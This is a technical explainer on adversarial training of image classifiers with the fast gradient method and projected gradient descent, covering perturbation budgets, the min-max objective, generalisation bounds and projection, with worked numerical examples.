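# Adversarial training with the fast gradient method and projected gradient descent, and its generalisation guarantees

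## Adversarial examples, the training objective and what a guarantee says

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models, most often neural networks that classify images, harder to fool. An algorithm slightly alters each training example in a direction that raises the network's error, and the network learns from the altered version. The algorithm is usually either the fast gradient method (FGM), which takes a single step, or projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several. Many other defences seemed effective until someone tested them with a stronger attack. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) judge that adversarial training has "arguably" had the greatest practical success among existing approaches.

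A network that withstands altered versions of its training images often still fails on altered versions of new images. Since about 2018, theorists have been trying to prove upper bounds on this drop in performance. Their theorems need careful reading, because nearly identical wording can refer to different quantities.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015). GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, choosing each direction from the gradient of the network's loss (how fast the loss rises as that pixel value changes). Although the two pictures look identical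 to people, the network labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

The change is about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that it is slightly too small for a standard image file to store. The same paper corrects the common misunderstanding that adversarial changes must be invisible by definition, since a visible change that causes the mistake also counts.

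Other networks share the weakness that the panda example shows. Goodfellow and his co-authors cite 2014 work by Szegedy and others in which a single adversarial example often fooled several classifiers, including ones with different architectures or training data. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that small changes to an image still make models that combine vision and language describe it wrongly.

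### The perturbation budget

With no limit on the alteration the problem is trivial, since an attacker could simply swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. So researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest size a change may have, and a norm in which to measure size. Write x for the original input, as a list of pixel values, and x′ for the altered one. Two budget sets cover most of the literature:

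B∞(x, ε) = all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

B₂(x, ε) = all x′ with √(Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²) ≤ ε

The ℓ∞ set is a box, so the attacker can change every pixel value by up to ε at the same time. Hanneke and Shaeiri call this set a standard choice for images. The ℓ2 set is a ball, which limits the total length of the change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

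CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, illustrates the difference between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, which here run from 0 to 1. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, about 0.031. Changing every value by this much produces a change of Euclidean length (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. A common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rules out that change but allows a single value to move by half its range. A network that resists one kind of change therefore need not resist the other, and accuracy under attack means little unless the norm and budget are known.

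*VanillaBench* (2026) reports on robust CIFAR-10 classifiers that correctly classify 82–94% of unaltered images. Their accuracy falls to 27–64% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

The budget has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same everywhere in the set; otherwise training would penalise a network for being correct. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make this condition explicit in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Even with a small budget, the sets only roughly capture which images look the same to a person. Rotating a picture by a few degrees barely changes how it looks, yet can move it far outside both sets. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) defends norm balls on the more modest grounds that they make the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

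### The min-max objective

Let f_w be a network with weights w, let y be the correct label of x, and let ℓ be a loss, a number that is large when the network's output is wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single formula. In the present notation it is

min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of ℓ(f_w(x′), y) ]

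where E is the average over the distribution that produces the data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem: hold the weights still and find the allowed input with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem, to choose weights for which even that highest loss is low. The order matters. Every update to the weights can move the worst input, so nobody can compute a set of altered images once and train on it from then on.

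The formula is attractive because it targets the highest loss in the budget set. If that loss is small, the loss is small at every point in the set, and no allowed attack, known or not yet invented, can fool the network there.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size. The loss has many local maxima as a function of the input, and *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) describes true adversarial examples as NP-hard to obtain. Practitioners instead train on the output of FGM or PGD, which makes the method feasible but changes the objective it minimises.

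### Ordinary, attack-specific and adversarial loss

At any one example there are now three numbers to keep apart:

- The **ordinary loss** is ℓ(f_w(x), y), the loss on the unaltered input.
- The **attack-specific loss** is ℓ(f_w(A(x)), y), where A(x) is the altered input that one named attack A, such as FGM or PGD, returns.
- The **adversarial loss** is the maximum of ℓ(f_w(x′), y) over all x′ in the budget set.

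The attack-specific loss never exceeds the adversarial loss, because an attack that respects the budget returns a point in the budget set, and the adversarial loss is the maximum loss over that set. The two are equal only when the attack finds a point that attains this maximum. Suppose the loss at some photograph is 0.2, FGM finds a point with loss 1.1, PGD finds one with 1.6, and the true maximum is 2.0. The losses found by FGM and PGD are lower bounds on the adversarial loss, but they give no upper bound.

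The ordinary loss also cannot exceed the adversarial loss, because the budget set includes the unaltered input. The attack-specific loss can be higher or lower than the ordinary loss. It can be lower, for example, when an attack overshoots a maximum of the loss and ends at a point where the loss is lower than at the original input.

An example counts towards the adversarial error rate if the network misclassifies any point in its budget set. With three or more classes, checking only the point of highest loss can miss a misclassified point. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. At one point, the network might give the correct class 0.40 and two rivals 0.30 each, so its answer is correct and the loss is 0.92. At another, it might give the correct class 0.45 and a rival 0.50, so its answer is wrong but the loss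 is only 0.80.

Uesato and colleagues showed that a network's accuracy against a particular attack can be far higher than its accuracy against worst-case inputs. They tested published defences with stronger attacks. PixelDefend, which tries to clean up an image before classifying it, fell from 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 to under 10%, and a denoising defence for ImageNet fell from 75% to zero. These defences had made bad inputs hard for particular attacks to find but had not removed them. The new attacks reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from Mądry's group only slightly from its original 47%. This is encouraging, but the evidence still comes from attacks, so 47% is only an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy.

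The theorems also differ in which loss they bound. Farnia and colleagues proved a separate bound for each of several attacks, including FGM and PGD. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, argue that a bound against a single attack gives only a limited guarantee, because attacks keep improving, and they bound the adversarial loss instead. Their approach gives the stronger guarantee, because an upper limit on average adversarial loss is also an upper limit on the average loss under every attack within the budget, while a limit on the loss under FGM does not limit the adversarial loss.

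### The robust generalisation gap

Each of these losses is for a single example. The training average is the mean loss over the n training examples, and the population average is the expected loss on a new example drawn from the distribution. Researchers can compute the training average for a given attack, but they can only estimate the population average, using a held-out test set. The robust generalisation gap is the population average minus the training average, using the same kind of loss, adversarial or attack-specific, for both.

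Xiao and colleagues cite Mądry's experiments, in which this gap was as large as 50% for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and contrast it with the small gap usual in ordinary training. The gap is also a concern for language models, where the alteration may be a small shift in the numerical vectors that represent the text. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that researchers there have worked hard on the inner maximisation but have not addressed the gap.

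A network can have a small gap and still have poor robustness. The accuracies below are invented for a task with ten equally common classes. An image counts as correct only if the network correctly classifies every point in the image's budget set.

| Classifier | Training images | New images | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 96% | 51% | 45 |
| B | 57% | 52% | 5 |
| C | 23% | 22% | 1 |
| Always answers "cat" | 10% | 10% | 0 |

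Classifiers A and B are about equally useful on new images, although their gaps differ by a factor of nine. The classifier that always answers "cat" has no gap, and no perturbation can change its answer, but it is useless. An argument for robustness therefore needs both a theorem that limits the gap and a low loss on the training data, which the trainer has to achieve and measure.

### Reading a bound

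Most of the results take a common form: with probability 1−δ, population loss is at most training loss plus a term shrinking with n. (Here δ is a small failure probability, though many papers also use the letter for the perturbation.) More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, use a standard inequality of this type. For a loss that lies between 0 and 1 it becomes

population average ≤ training average + 2·R + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

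where R measures how rich the class of possible networks is.

The probability refers to the draw of the training set. The inequality can fail if the training set is too unrepresentative, but the chance of this is at most δ. δ is not the chance that an attack succeeds on a new image. Making δ much smaller adds little to the bound. With 50,000 training images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the last term is about 0.007 when δ is one in a hundred and about 0.012 when δ is one in a million.

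The term R is in the inequality because training fits the weights to the data, so the inequality has to hold for every network in the class at once. If the network were chosen before anyone looked at the data, R would not be needed, because the training average would be an ordinary sample average and would settle near its expected value.

The guarantee holds only if new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples and the perturbation budget stays the same. If the average training loss is measured under PGD, a bound for PGD covers new data under that same attack but not under stronger ones. Even a bound on adversarial loss applies to an average, so it does not guarantee robustness for a particular image. A guarantee for a single image requires what Zhao describes as a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within a given radius of that input changes the prediction.

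A correct bound can still be vacuous, meaning that it rules out nothing that was possible anyway. For example, an error rate can never exceed 1, so a proof that it is at most 14 adds no information. Suppose the complexity term in a bound were √(p/n), where p is the number of weights and n is the number of training images. For a network with ten million weights and 50,000 training images, the term would be √200, or about 14, and it would not drop below 1 until there were more than ten million images. Zhao points out that classical bounds based on counting parameters become vacuous for networks with many more parameters than examples. On the ten-class task above, even a bound of 0.9 on the adversarial error rate would be useless, since a classifier that always answers "cat" achieves it.

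A vacuous bound can still be of some use, because its formula may indicate which property of a network to control, though experiments must test whether controlling it helps. Farnia and colleagues based a training method on their bound. Non-vacuous bounds for adversarial error exist in restricted settings. Xiao and colleagues mention one by Mustafa and others for stochastic networks, whose weights are random.

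The proofs mainly use three tools. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels on a sample, and smaller values give tighter bounds. A PAC-Bayes bound grows with the distance between a distribution over the learned weights and another distribution fixed before anyone saw the data. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change an algorithm's loss on any example. Attacks make all three tools harder to use, because a small change in the weights also changes which perturbation the attack returns.

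## The fast gradient method, 2014 to 2016

The first method for finding adversarial examples was slow because each image needed its own optimisation run. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise c·|r| plus the loss for the wrong label, and also searched over the constant c.

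Training a small network on a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples brought its test error on MNIST below 1.2%. MNIST is a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The test error was 1.6% with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of the input space that random sampling almost never hits. They thought these pockets were nevertheless spread so densely, like the rational numbers, that one lies near every image. Their noise experiment seemed to fit this idea. Random noise strong enough to make digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy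 to zero.

### The linear explanation

In December 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler cause of adversarial examples, that networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear model gives an input x the score w·x, so adding δ to the input adds w·δ to the score. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the score rises most when every pixel changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This raises the score by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of pixels. For fixed ε and m, the increase is therefore larger for images with more pixels.

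For an MNIST image, n is 784. If every weight had size 0.05 and ε were 0.25, the aligned change would move the score by 9.8. Changes of ±0.25 with random signs would mostly cancel, typically moving the score by about 0.35. A linear model, which has no isolated pockets of misclassified inputs, can therefore tolerate heavy random noise and still fail on a small aligned change.

Some of the best evidence for this view was already in the 2013 results. Szegedy and colleagues needed an average distortion of 0.062 to fool one of their linear classifiers, about the same as for their networks with two hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that misclassified points fill long continuous stretches along the attack direction. They also found that when a deep network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial image, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.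 In the same comparison, a radial basis function network, which is deliberately non-linear, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time.

Linearity is probably only part of the explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that it does not account for all the shared mistakes, and *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* offers a rival hypothesis, that a linear boundary tilts towards the data because it overfits noisy training points. Whichever explanation is correct, the attack derived from the linear view needs the loss to be roughly linear inside the budget set.

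### Deriving the perturbation

Hold the weights fixed and shorten ℓ(f_w(x), y) to ℓ(x). From here on δ stands for the perturbation x′ − x, no longer for a failure probability. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one entry per pixel value. Near x,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·g

The first term on the right does not involve δ, so the attacker only has to maximise δ·g over the budget set. Farnia and colleagues define FGM this way for any norm.

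Under an ℓ∞ budget the pixel values do not compete with one another. The product δᵢgᵢ can be at most ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Doing this for every i gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε·sign(g), with linear gain ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

Under an ℓ2 budget they do compete, because moving one value uses up length that another could have used. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that δ·g is at most ‖δ‖₂‖g‖₂, with equality when δ points along g. So

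δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, with linear gain ε‖g‖₂

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) applied this ℓ2 version to word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a network.

Both gains have the form ε‖g‖_*, where ‖g‖_* is the dual norm of g, the largest value of δ·g over all δ of size at most 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) solved the problem for the family of ℓp norms in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*. At p = 1, where the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the entire budget goes to the pixel value with the steepest gradient.

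Take g = (3, −4, 0) and ε = 0.5:

| Budget norm | Perturbation δ | Dual norm of g | Linear gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ℓ∞ | (0.5, −0.5, 0) | 7 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2 | (0.3, −0.4, 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.5, 0) | 4 | 2.0 |

FGSM ignores the sizes of the slopes, so it moves the first and second values equally far. Its gain is larger because its budget allows a larger set of perturbations. The vector (0.5, −0.5, 0), for example, has Euclidean length 0.71, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget.

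The attack requires only one gradient, which backpropagation computes in the same way as the gradients for training. Lyu and colleagues estimate that a straightforward implementation roughly doubles training time.

### Logistic regression, where the method is exact

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Its margin on an example is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the example is classified correctly, and its loss is ln(1 + exp(−margin)). The gradient of this loss with respect to x is a positive number times −y·w, so FGSM returns δ = −εy·sign(w).

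The loss always falls as the margin rises, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most. A perturbation changes the margin by y(w·δ), and within an ℓ∞ budget the lowest possible value of that is −ε‖w‖₁. FGSM attains it. The adversarial loss therefore has a closed form, which Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, state for a model without the constant b:

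adversarial loss = ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

(The version Goodfellow and colleagues published also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by the label, which is correct only for y = +1.) The perturbation here is exactly the worst case, but the linear estimate of the loss is too low, because the loss curves upwards and so rises by more than δ·g.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images perturbed by the fast gradient method with ε = 0.25.

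The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like the familiar ℓ1 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss and pushes weights towards zero. But adversarial training subtracts it from the margin, inside the logarithm, and its effect then depends on how well the model already does. With ε‖w‖₁ = 0.3:

| Margin before attack | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss | Rise from attack | Rise from ℓ1 penalty |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
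| −3 | 3.049 | 3.336 | 0.288 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.403 | 0.090 | 0.300 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0009 | 0.300 |

When the model classifies an example correctly and with confidence, the adversarial term nearly vanishes, but the penalty is still the full 0.3. If the model fits badly and most margins are negative, the adversarial term hardly shrinks, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training then makes the underfitting worse.

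The ℓ1 penalty corresponds to a stronger adversary than the one in adversarial training. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, let the adversary shift the whole data distribution, as long as the average distance moved is at most ε. If labels cannot change, the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus ε times the dual norm of w. Because only the average distance is limited, the adversary can leave most examples unchanged and move a few very far, to where the loss rises at its steepest rate. Adversarial training prevents this by limiting how far each example can move.

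Adversarial training and ℓ1 penalties differ more in deep networks. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

### The training loop

Goodfellow and colleagues did not train on perturbed images alone. They minimised a mixture,

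α·ℓ(x) + (1 − α)·ℓ(x + ε·sign(g))

with α = 0.5, a first guess that worked well enough for them not to explore others. One update goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples and compute g for each, with the current weights.
2. Form the perturbed copies x + ε·sign(g).
3. Compute the mixed loss on the originals and the copies.
4. Take a gradient step on the weights, treating the perturbations as constants.
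5. Discard the copies and start again with the new weights.

Under the linear approximation, the mixture becomes ℓ(x) + (1 − α)ε‖g‖₁. To first order, the training therefore penalises steep loss around the training images, and α = 0.5 halves the penalty relative to α = 0. The min-max objective of Mądry's group corresponds to α = 0, with a better attack replacing the single step.

The fourth step ignores how the perturbation changes with the weights, which a full derivative would include. For FGSM, including this dependence would be useless because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues tried smoother perturbations that let training account for this dependence, but found them much less effective as regularisers. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) found the full derivative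 in a related method so volatile that they dropped it, and generalisation improved.

A perturbation of fixed size ε also has little effect if training can enlarge the values it perturbs. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to hidden layers with unbounded activations, the activations grew until the perturbation no longer mattered. Word embeddings can grow in the same way, so Miyato and colleagues normalised them. Their text method was intended to improve accuracy on ordinary text. They did not present it as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no actual word and an attacker would presumably have no access to the embedding layer.

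### Results on MNIST

Before adversarial training, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier to 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A perturbation of 0.25 is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and people can still read the digits.

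The first benefit of adversarial training was a lower error rate on ordinary images. It reduced the error rate of a maxout network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%, but this is weak evidence because the difference is only ten test images. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, gave a clearer result. It overfitted slightly under ordinary training, with an error rate of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error rate averaged 0.782% over five runs, four at 0.77% and one at 0.83%. Goodfellow and colleagues used the error on perturbed validation images to decide when to stop training, because the error on clean ones had levelled off.

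Adversarial training reduced the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident when it was wrong, with an average confidence of 81.4% on its errors. It misclassified 19.6% of the perturbed images made for the original network, while the original network misclassified 40.9% of those made for the adversarially trained one.

Two control networks were trained on random noise of the same maximum size to check whether any disturbance of the training images would work as well as one based on the gradient. The network trained with noise of ±ε on every pixel had an error rate of 86.2% under FGSM, and the one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε had 90.4%. Noise gave almost no protection, as the cancellation argument predicts. The 17.9% error rate for adversarial training, however, was measured only with the attack used in training,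 and later work found that single-step training can fail badly against multi-step attacks.

Lyu and colleagues argued that the ℓ2 form should work better than FGSM, because ‖g‖₁ penalises gradients of equal length differently depending on their direction. Their maxout network trained with ℓ2 perturbations had 0.78% error on clean MNIST images, which is lower than the 0.84% first reported for FGSM but about the same as the 0.782% of the larger network. With convolutional networks, the error was 0.39% for the ℓ2 form and 0.41% for FGSM, a difference of two images. They measured robustness only with Gaussian noise, so their results don't show which form resists attacks better.

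### When the linear approximation fails

The next term in the expansion of the loss shows what FGM leaves out:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·g + ½ δᵀHδ

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and it describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. If λ is the largest absolute curvature in any direction, the second-order term has size at most ½λ‖δ‖₂². For an ℓ2 step of length ε, the linear gain is ε‖g‖₂, so the linear approximation is accurate when ελ is well below 2‖g‖₂. It gets worse with a larger ε, a more sharply curved loss or a smaller gradient at the starting point. An FGSM step can have length ε√n, about 55ε on a CIFAR-10 image, so the error from curvature can be much larger.

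In the earlier example, g = (3, −4, 0) and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.5. Suppose also that H is diagonal, with entries −16, 0 and 40. FGSM moves to (0.5, −0.5, 0), where its linear approximation gives a gain of 3.5.

- Along the first value the loss changes by 3t − 8t² for a move of t. This peaks at t = 0.19 with a gain of 0.28, and by t = 0.5 the loss has dropped 0.5 below where it started.
- The second value has no curvature, and delivers the expected gain of 2.
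- The third has zero slope, so FGSM leaves it alone. Moving it by 0.5 in either direction would have added 5.

The actual gain is 1.5, but the largest possible gain is about 7.3. FGSM overshot one value and missed the most damaging one. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) makes the related criticism that a single step of fixed size ε explores too little of the budget set.

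Lyu and colleagues also derived a second-order term for the ℓ2 attack, ½ε²‖g‖₂², but they replaced H with an approximation that omits the network's own curvature. Their term is never negative, so it cannot account for an overshoot like the one above.

The linear term disappears in virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2015 and which needs no labels. The method seeks the perturbation that most changes the network's own predicted probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. At δ = 0 the predictions agree, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero for every image, which leaves FGM with no direction to follow. The worst small perturbation instead lies along the direction in which the divergence curves upwards most steeply, as measured by H. Miyato and colleagues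 approximate this direction by starting from a random one, multiplying it by H and rescaling the result. They avoid computing H by estimating the product from a gradient taken a short distance away from x. In their experiments, one round of this procedure was enough.

For the ordinary loss, an attacker can still use the gradient but take smaller steps, recomputing g after each one. In the three-value example, the first value would then stop near where the loss peaks. The third value would still not change unless the attack began from a slightly shifted image, because its slope is zero at the original starting point.

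## Projected gradient descent and the projection step, 2016 to 2018

In the summer of 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio replaced FGSM's one long step with many short ones (*Adversarial examples in the physical world*, 2016). Their basic iterative method clips every pixel value to within ε of its original value after each step. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, they changed each value by 1 per step and took 1.25ε steps (ε + 4 for ε above 16), which was enough to reach the edge of the allowed range while keeping the computation manageable. A second version is designed to make the network predict the class to which it gives the lowest probability, by lowering the loss for that label at each step.

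Later that year, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported how much repeating the step strengthened attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. A single FGSM step produced an error rate of 63–69% for budgets ε between 2 and 32, as one would expect if the linear approximation is accurate only close to the original image. Repeated steps at ε = 8 raised the error rate to about 74%, and repeated steps towards the least likely class raised it to 98%.

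Kurakin and colleagues also trained the network on single-step examples aimed at the least likely class. At ε = 8, its accuracy against that same single-step attack rose from 27.2% to 74.5%, close to its accuracy on clean images. Against the repeated version of the attack, it rose only from 1.8% to 3.0%. Training on repeated-step examples took a lot of computation and did not make the network robust either, and they suspected that much larger networks might be necessary. In their usual batches, half the images were attacked, but each counted only 0.3 times as much as a clean image, so attacked images had about 23% of the weight in the loss.

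Mądry and colleagues got a different result seven months later, on much smaller images. They trained only on attacked images, using the attack researchers now call PGD.

### The algorithm

Write δ₀, δ₁, δ₂ and so on for the successive perturbations of one training image x. PGD training with K attack steps of size α then goes as follows:

1. Draw δ₀ at random from the budget set.
2. Compute gₖ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at x + δₖ. Hold the weights fixed.
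3. Move to δₖ + α·dₖ, where dₖ is an uphill direction computed from gₖ. For an ℓ∞ budget, dₖ = sign(gₖ).
4. Project the result onto the budget set, and call it δₖ₊₁.
5. Repeat the second, third and fourth steps until there have been K moves.
6. Take a gradient step on the weights to lower the loss at x + δ_K, treating δ_K as a constant.

The attack increases the loss, so the name "descent" fits only if one thinks of it as descending the negative of the loss. Farnia and colleagues call the attack the projected gradient method, or PGM.

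The example on which FGSM did badly shows what the extra steps buy. The gradient at the original image was (3, −4, 0), the second derivatives were −16, 0 and 40, and the ℓ∞ budget was 0.5. FGSM raised the loss by 1.5, when about 7.3 was possible. Suppose PGD starts at (−0.2, 0.1, 0.05) and takes steps of 0.1:

| Attack step | Perturbation | Change in loss |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.05) | −1.27 |
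| 2 | (0, −0.1, 0.25) | 1.65 |
| 4 | (0.2, −0.3, 0.45) | 5.53 |
| 5 | (0.1, −0.4, 0.5) | 6.82 |
| 6 | (0.2, −0.5, 0.5) | 7.28 |
| 7 | (0.1, −0.5, 0.5) | 7.22 |

The first value now stays near its peak at 0.19 instead of overshooting it. The second reaches the edge of the budget and stays there, because the projection undoes every further step. The random start moved the third value slightly off centre, where its slope is positive instead of zero, so the attack's steps then increased it. Had it started at −0.05, it would have gone to −0.5 and produced the same loss.

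A single random start per image is enough during training. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running the attack several times on each batch, since each image gets a new random start in every pass through the data.

### Projection

Projection moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point in the set, measured by Euclidean distance, and leaves a point already inside it unchanged. The set stays centred on the original image. If it were recentred on the latest image at each step, the perturbation could grow far beyond the budget.

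For an ℓ∞ budget the set is a box. The squared distance to a point is a sum with one term per pixel value, and the box limits each value separately, so one can minimise each term by itself. This amounts to clipping:

P(δ)ᵢ = max(−ε, min(ε, δᵢ))

For an ℓ2 budget the set is a ball, and the nearest point lies on the straight line back to the centre. Projection shrinks the whole vector:

P(δ) = δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

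If ε = 0.5 and δ = (0.7, −0.2), clipping gives (0.5, −0.2), because only the first value exceeds the limit. The ℓ2 length of δ is √0.53, or about 0.728, so projection under the ℓ2 budget multiplies both values by 0.5/0.728 and gives about (0.48, −0.14). This rescaling preserves the direction of the perturbation, which clipping usually changes.

The altered image must also have pixel values between 0 and 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget this adds no difficulty, because both constraints are boxes and the intersection of two boxes is a box. Each altered value x′ᵢ must lie between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(1, xᵢ + ε). Kurakin and colleagues wrote their clipping rule in this combined form.

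Projecting onto the overlap of a ball and a box is harder. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe the usual shortcut of projecting onto the pixel range first and the ball second. This always yields an allowed image, though not always the nearest one. Suppose two pixel values are 0.9 and 0.1, ε is 0.5, and a gradient step proposes the perturbation (0.6, 0.8). The first pixel can rise by at most 0.1 before it is fully white.

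| Method | Resulting perturbation | Distance from the proposed one |
|---|---|---:|
| Pixel range first, then ball | (0.062, 0.496) | 0.618 |
| Ball first, then pixel range | (0.100, 0.400) | 0.640 |
| Exact projection | (0.100, 0.490) | 0.588 |

An attack can still work with errors of this size, but a proof that relies on the properties of exact projection may not hold for the shortcut without further argument.

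### Why projection never moves two points apart

The generalisation proofs depend on how far an attack's output moves when the weights change slightly. Changing the weights changes the gradients, so two runs of the attack on the same image, one with the old weights and one with the new, drift apart. Projection cannot increase the distance between them if the allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Boxes and balls are convex, and so is their overlap.

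The proof has two parts. Let p be the projection of a point u onto a closed convex set C, and let c be any point of C. Then

(u − p)·(c − p) ≤ 0

The vector from p to u never makes an acute angle with the vector from p to any point c in C. If it did, moving a short way from p towards c would stay inside C, because C is convex, and would get closer to u, which is impossible because p is the closest point in C to u.

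Now let q be the projection of a second point v. Use the inequality twice, once for u with c = q and once for v with c = p:

(u − p)·(q − p) ≤ 0 and (v − q)·(p − q) ≤ 0

Adding the two and rearranging gives

‖p − q‖₂² ≤ (p − q)·(u − v) ≤ ‖p − q‖₂ ‖u − v‖₂

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by ‖p − q‖₂ leaves ‖p − q‖₂ ≤ ‖u − v‖₂. (If p and q coincide there is nothing to prove.) Mathematicians call a map with this property non-expansive.

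With ε = 0.5, the points (0.7, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.6) are 1 apart, while their projections are about 0.81 apart under the ℓ∞ budget and 0.75 apart under the ℓ2 budget. The guarantee that projection never increases distances depends on the allowed set being convex. If the set contained only −1 and 1, then −0.01 and 0.01 would project to −1 and 1, and the distance between them would grow from 0.02 to 2.

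Any amplification must therefore come from the gradient steps, and it can be large. If one entry of the gradient is 0.001 in one run and −0.001 in the other, a sign step moves that pixel value in opposite directions in the two runs and opens a gap of 2α.

### Choosing the direction, the step size and the number of steps

Farnia and colleagues define the direction dₖ as the perturbation FGM would return at the current point with a budget of 1. This is sign(gₖ) under an ℓ∞ budget and the normalised gradient gₖ/‖gₖ‖₂ under an ℓ2 budget. In both cases, the length of the step does not depend on the size of the gradient.

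An attack could also use the raw gradient, dₖ = gₖ, as in standard gradient ascent. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanishes on images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. In logistic regression, its size is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(margin)), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.0025 at a margin of 6. A raw-gradient attack would therefore take steps about 200 times shorter on the confident example, even though that example must move further to be misclassified.

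Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, compared attacks that step along the sign of the gradient, the raw gradient, and tanh(γg), a smooth approximation of the sign. The sign version was the strongest attack even on training images, and networks trained against the weaker attacks could remain vulnerable to it on those images. The same paper links the sign function to a larger generalisation gap. Mądry and colleagues' reason for using the sign function was that it makes the step size easier to choose.

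The step size α is easier to choose because a sign step moves every pixel value by exactly α, unless the projection shortens the move or the gradient for that value is zero. K steps can move a value by at most Kα. An attack that starts at the original image needs Kα to be at least ε to reach the edge of the box. One that starts at a random point may begin near one edge and need Kα to be nearly 2ε to reach the opposite edge.

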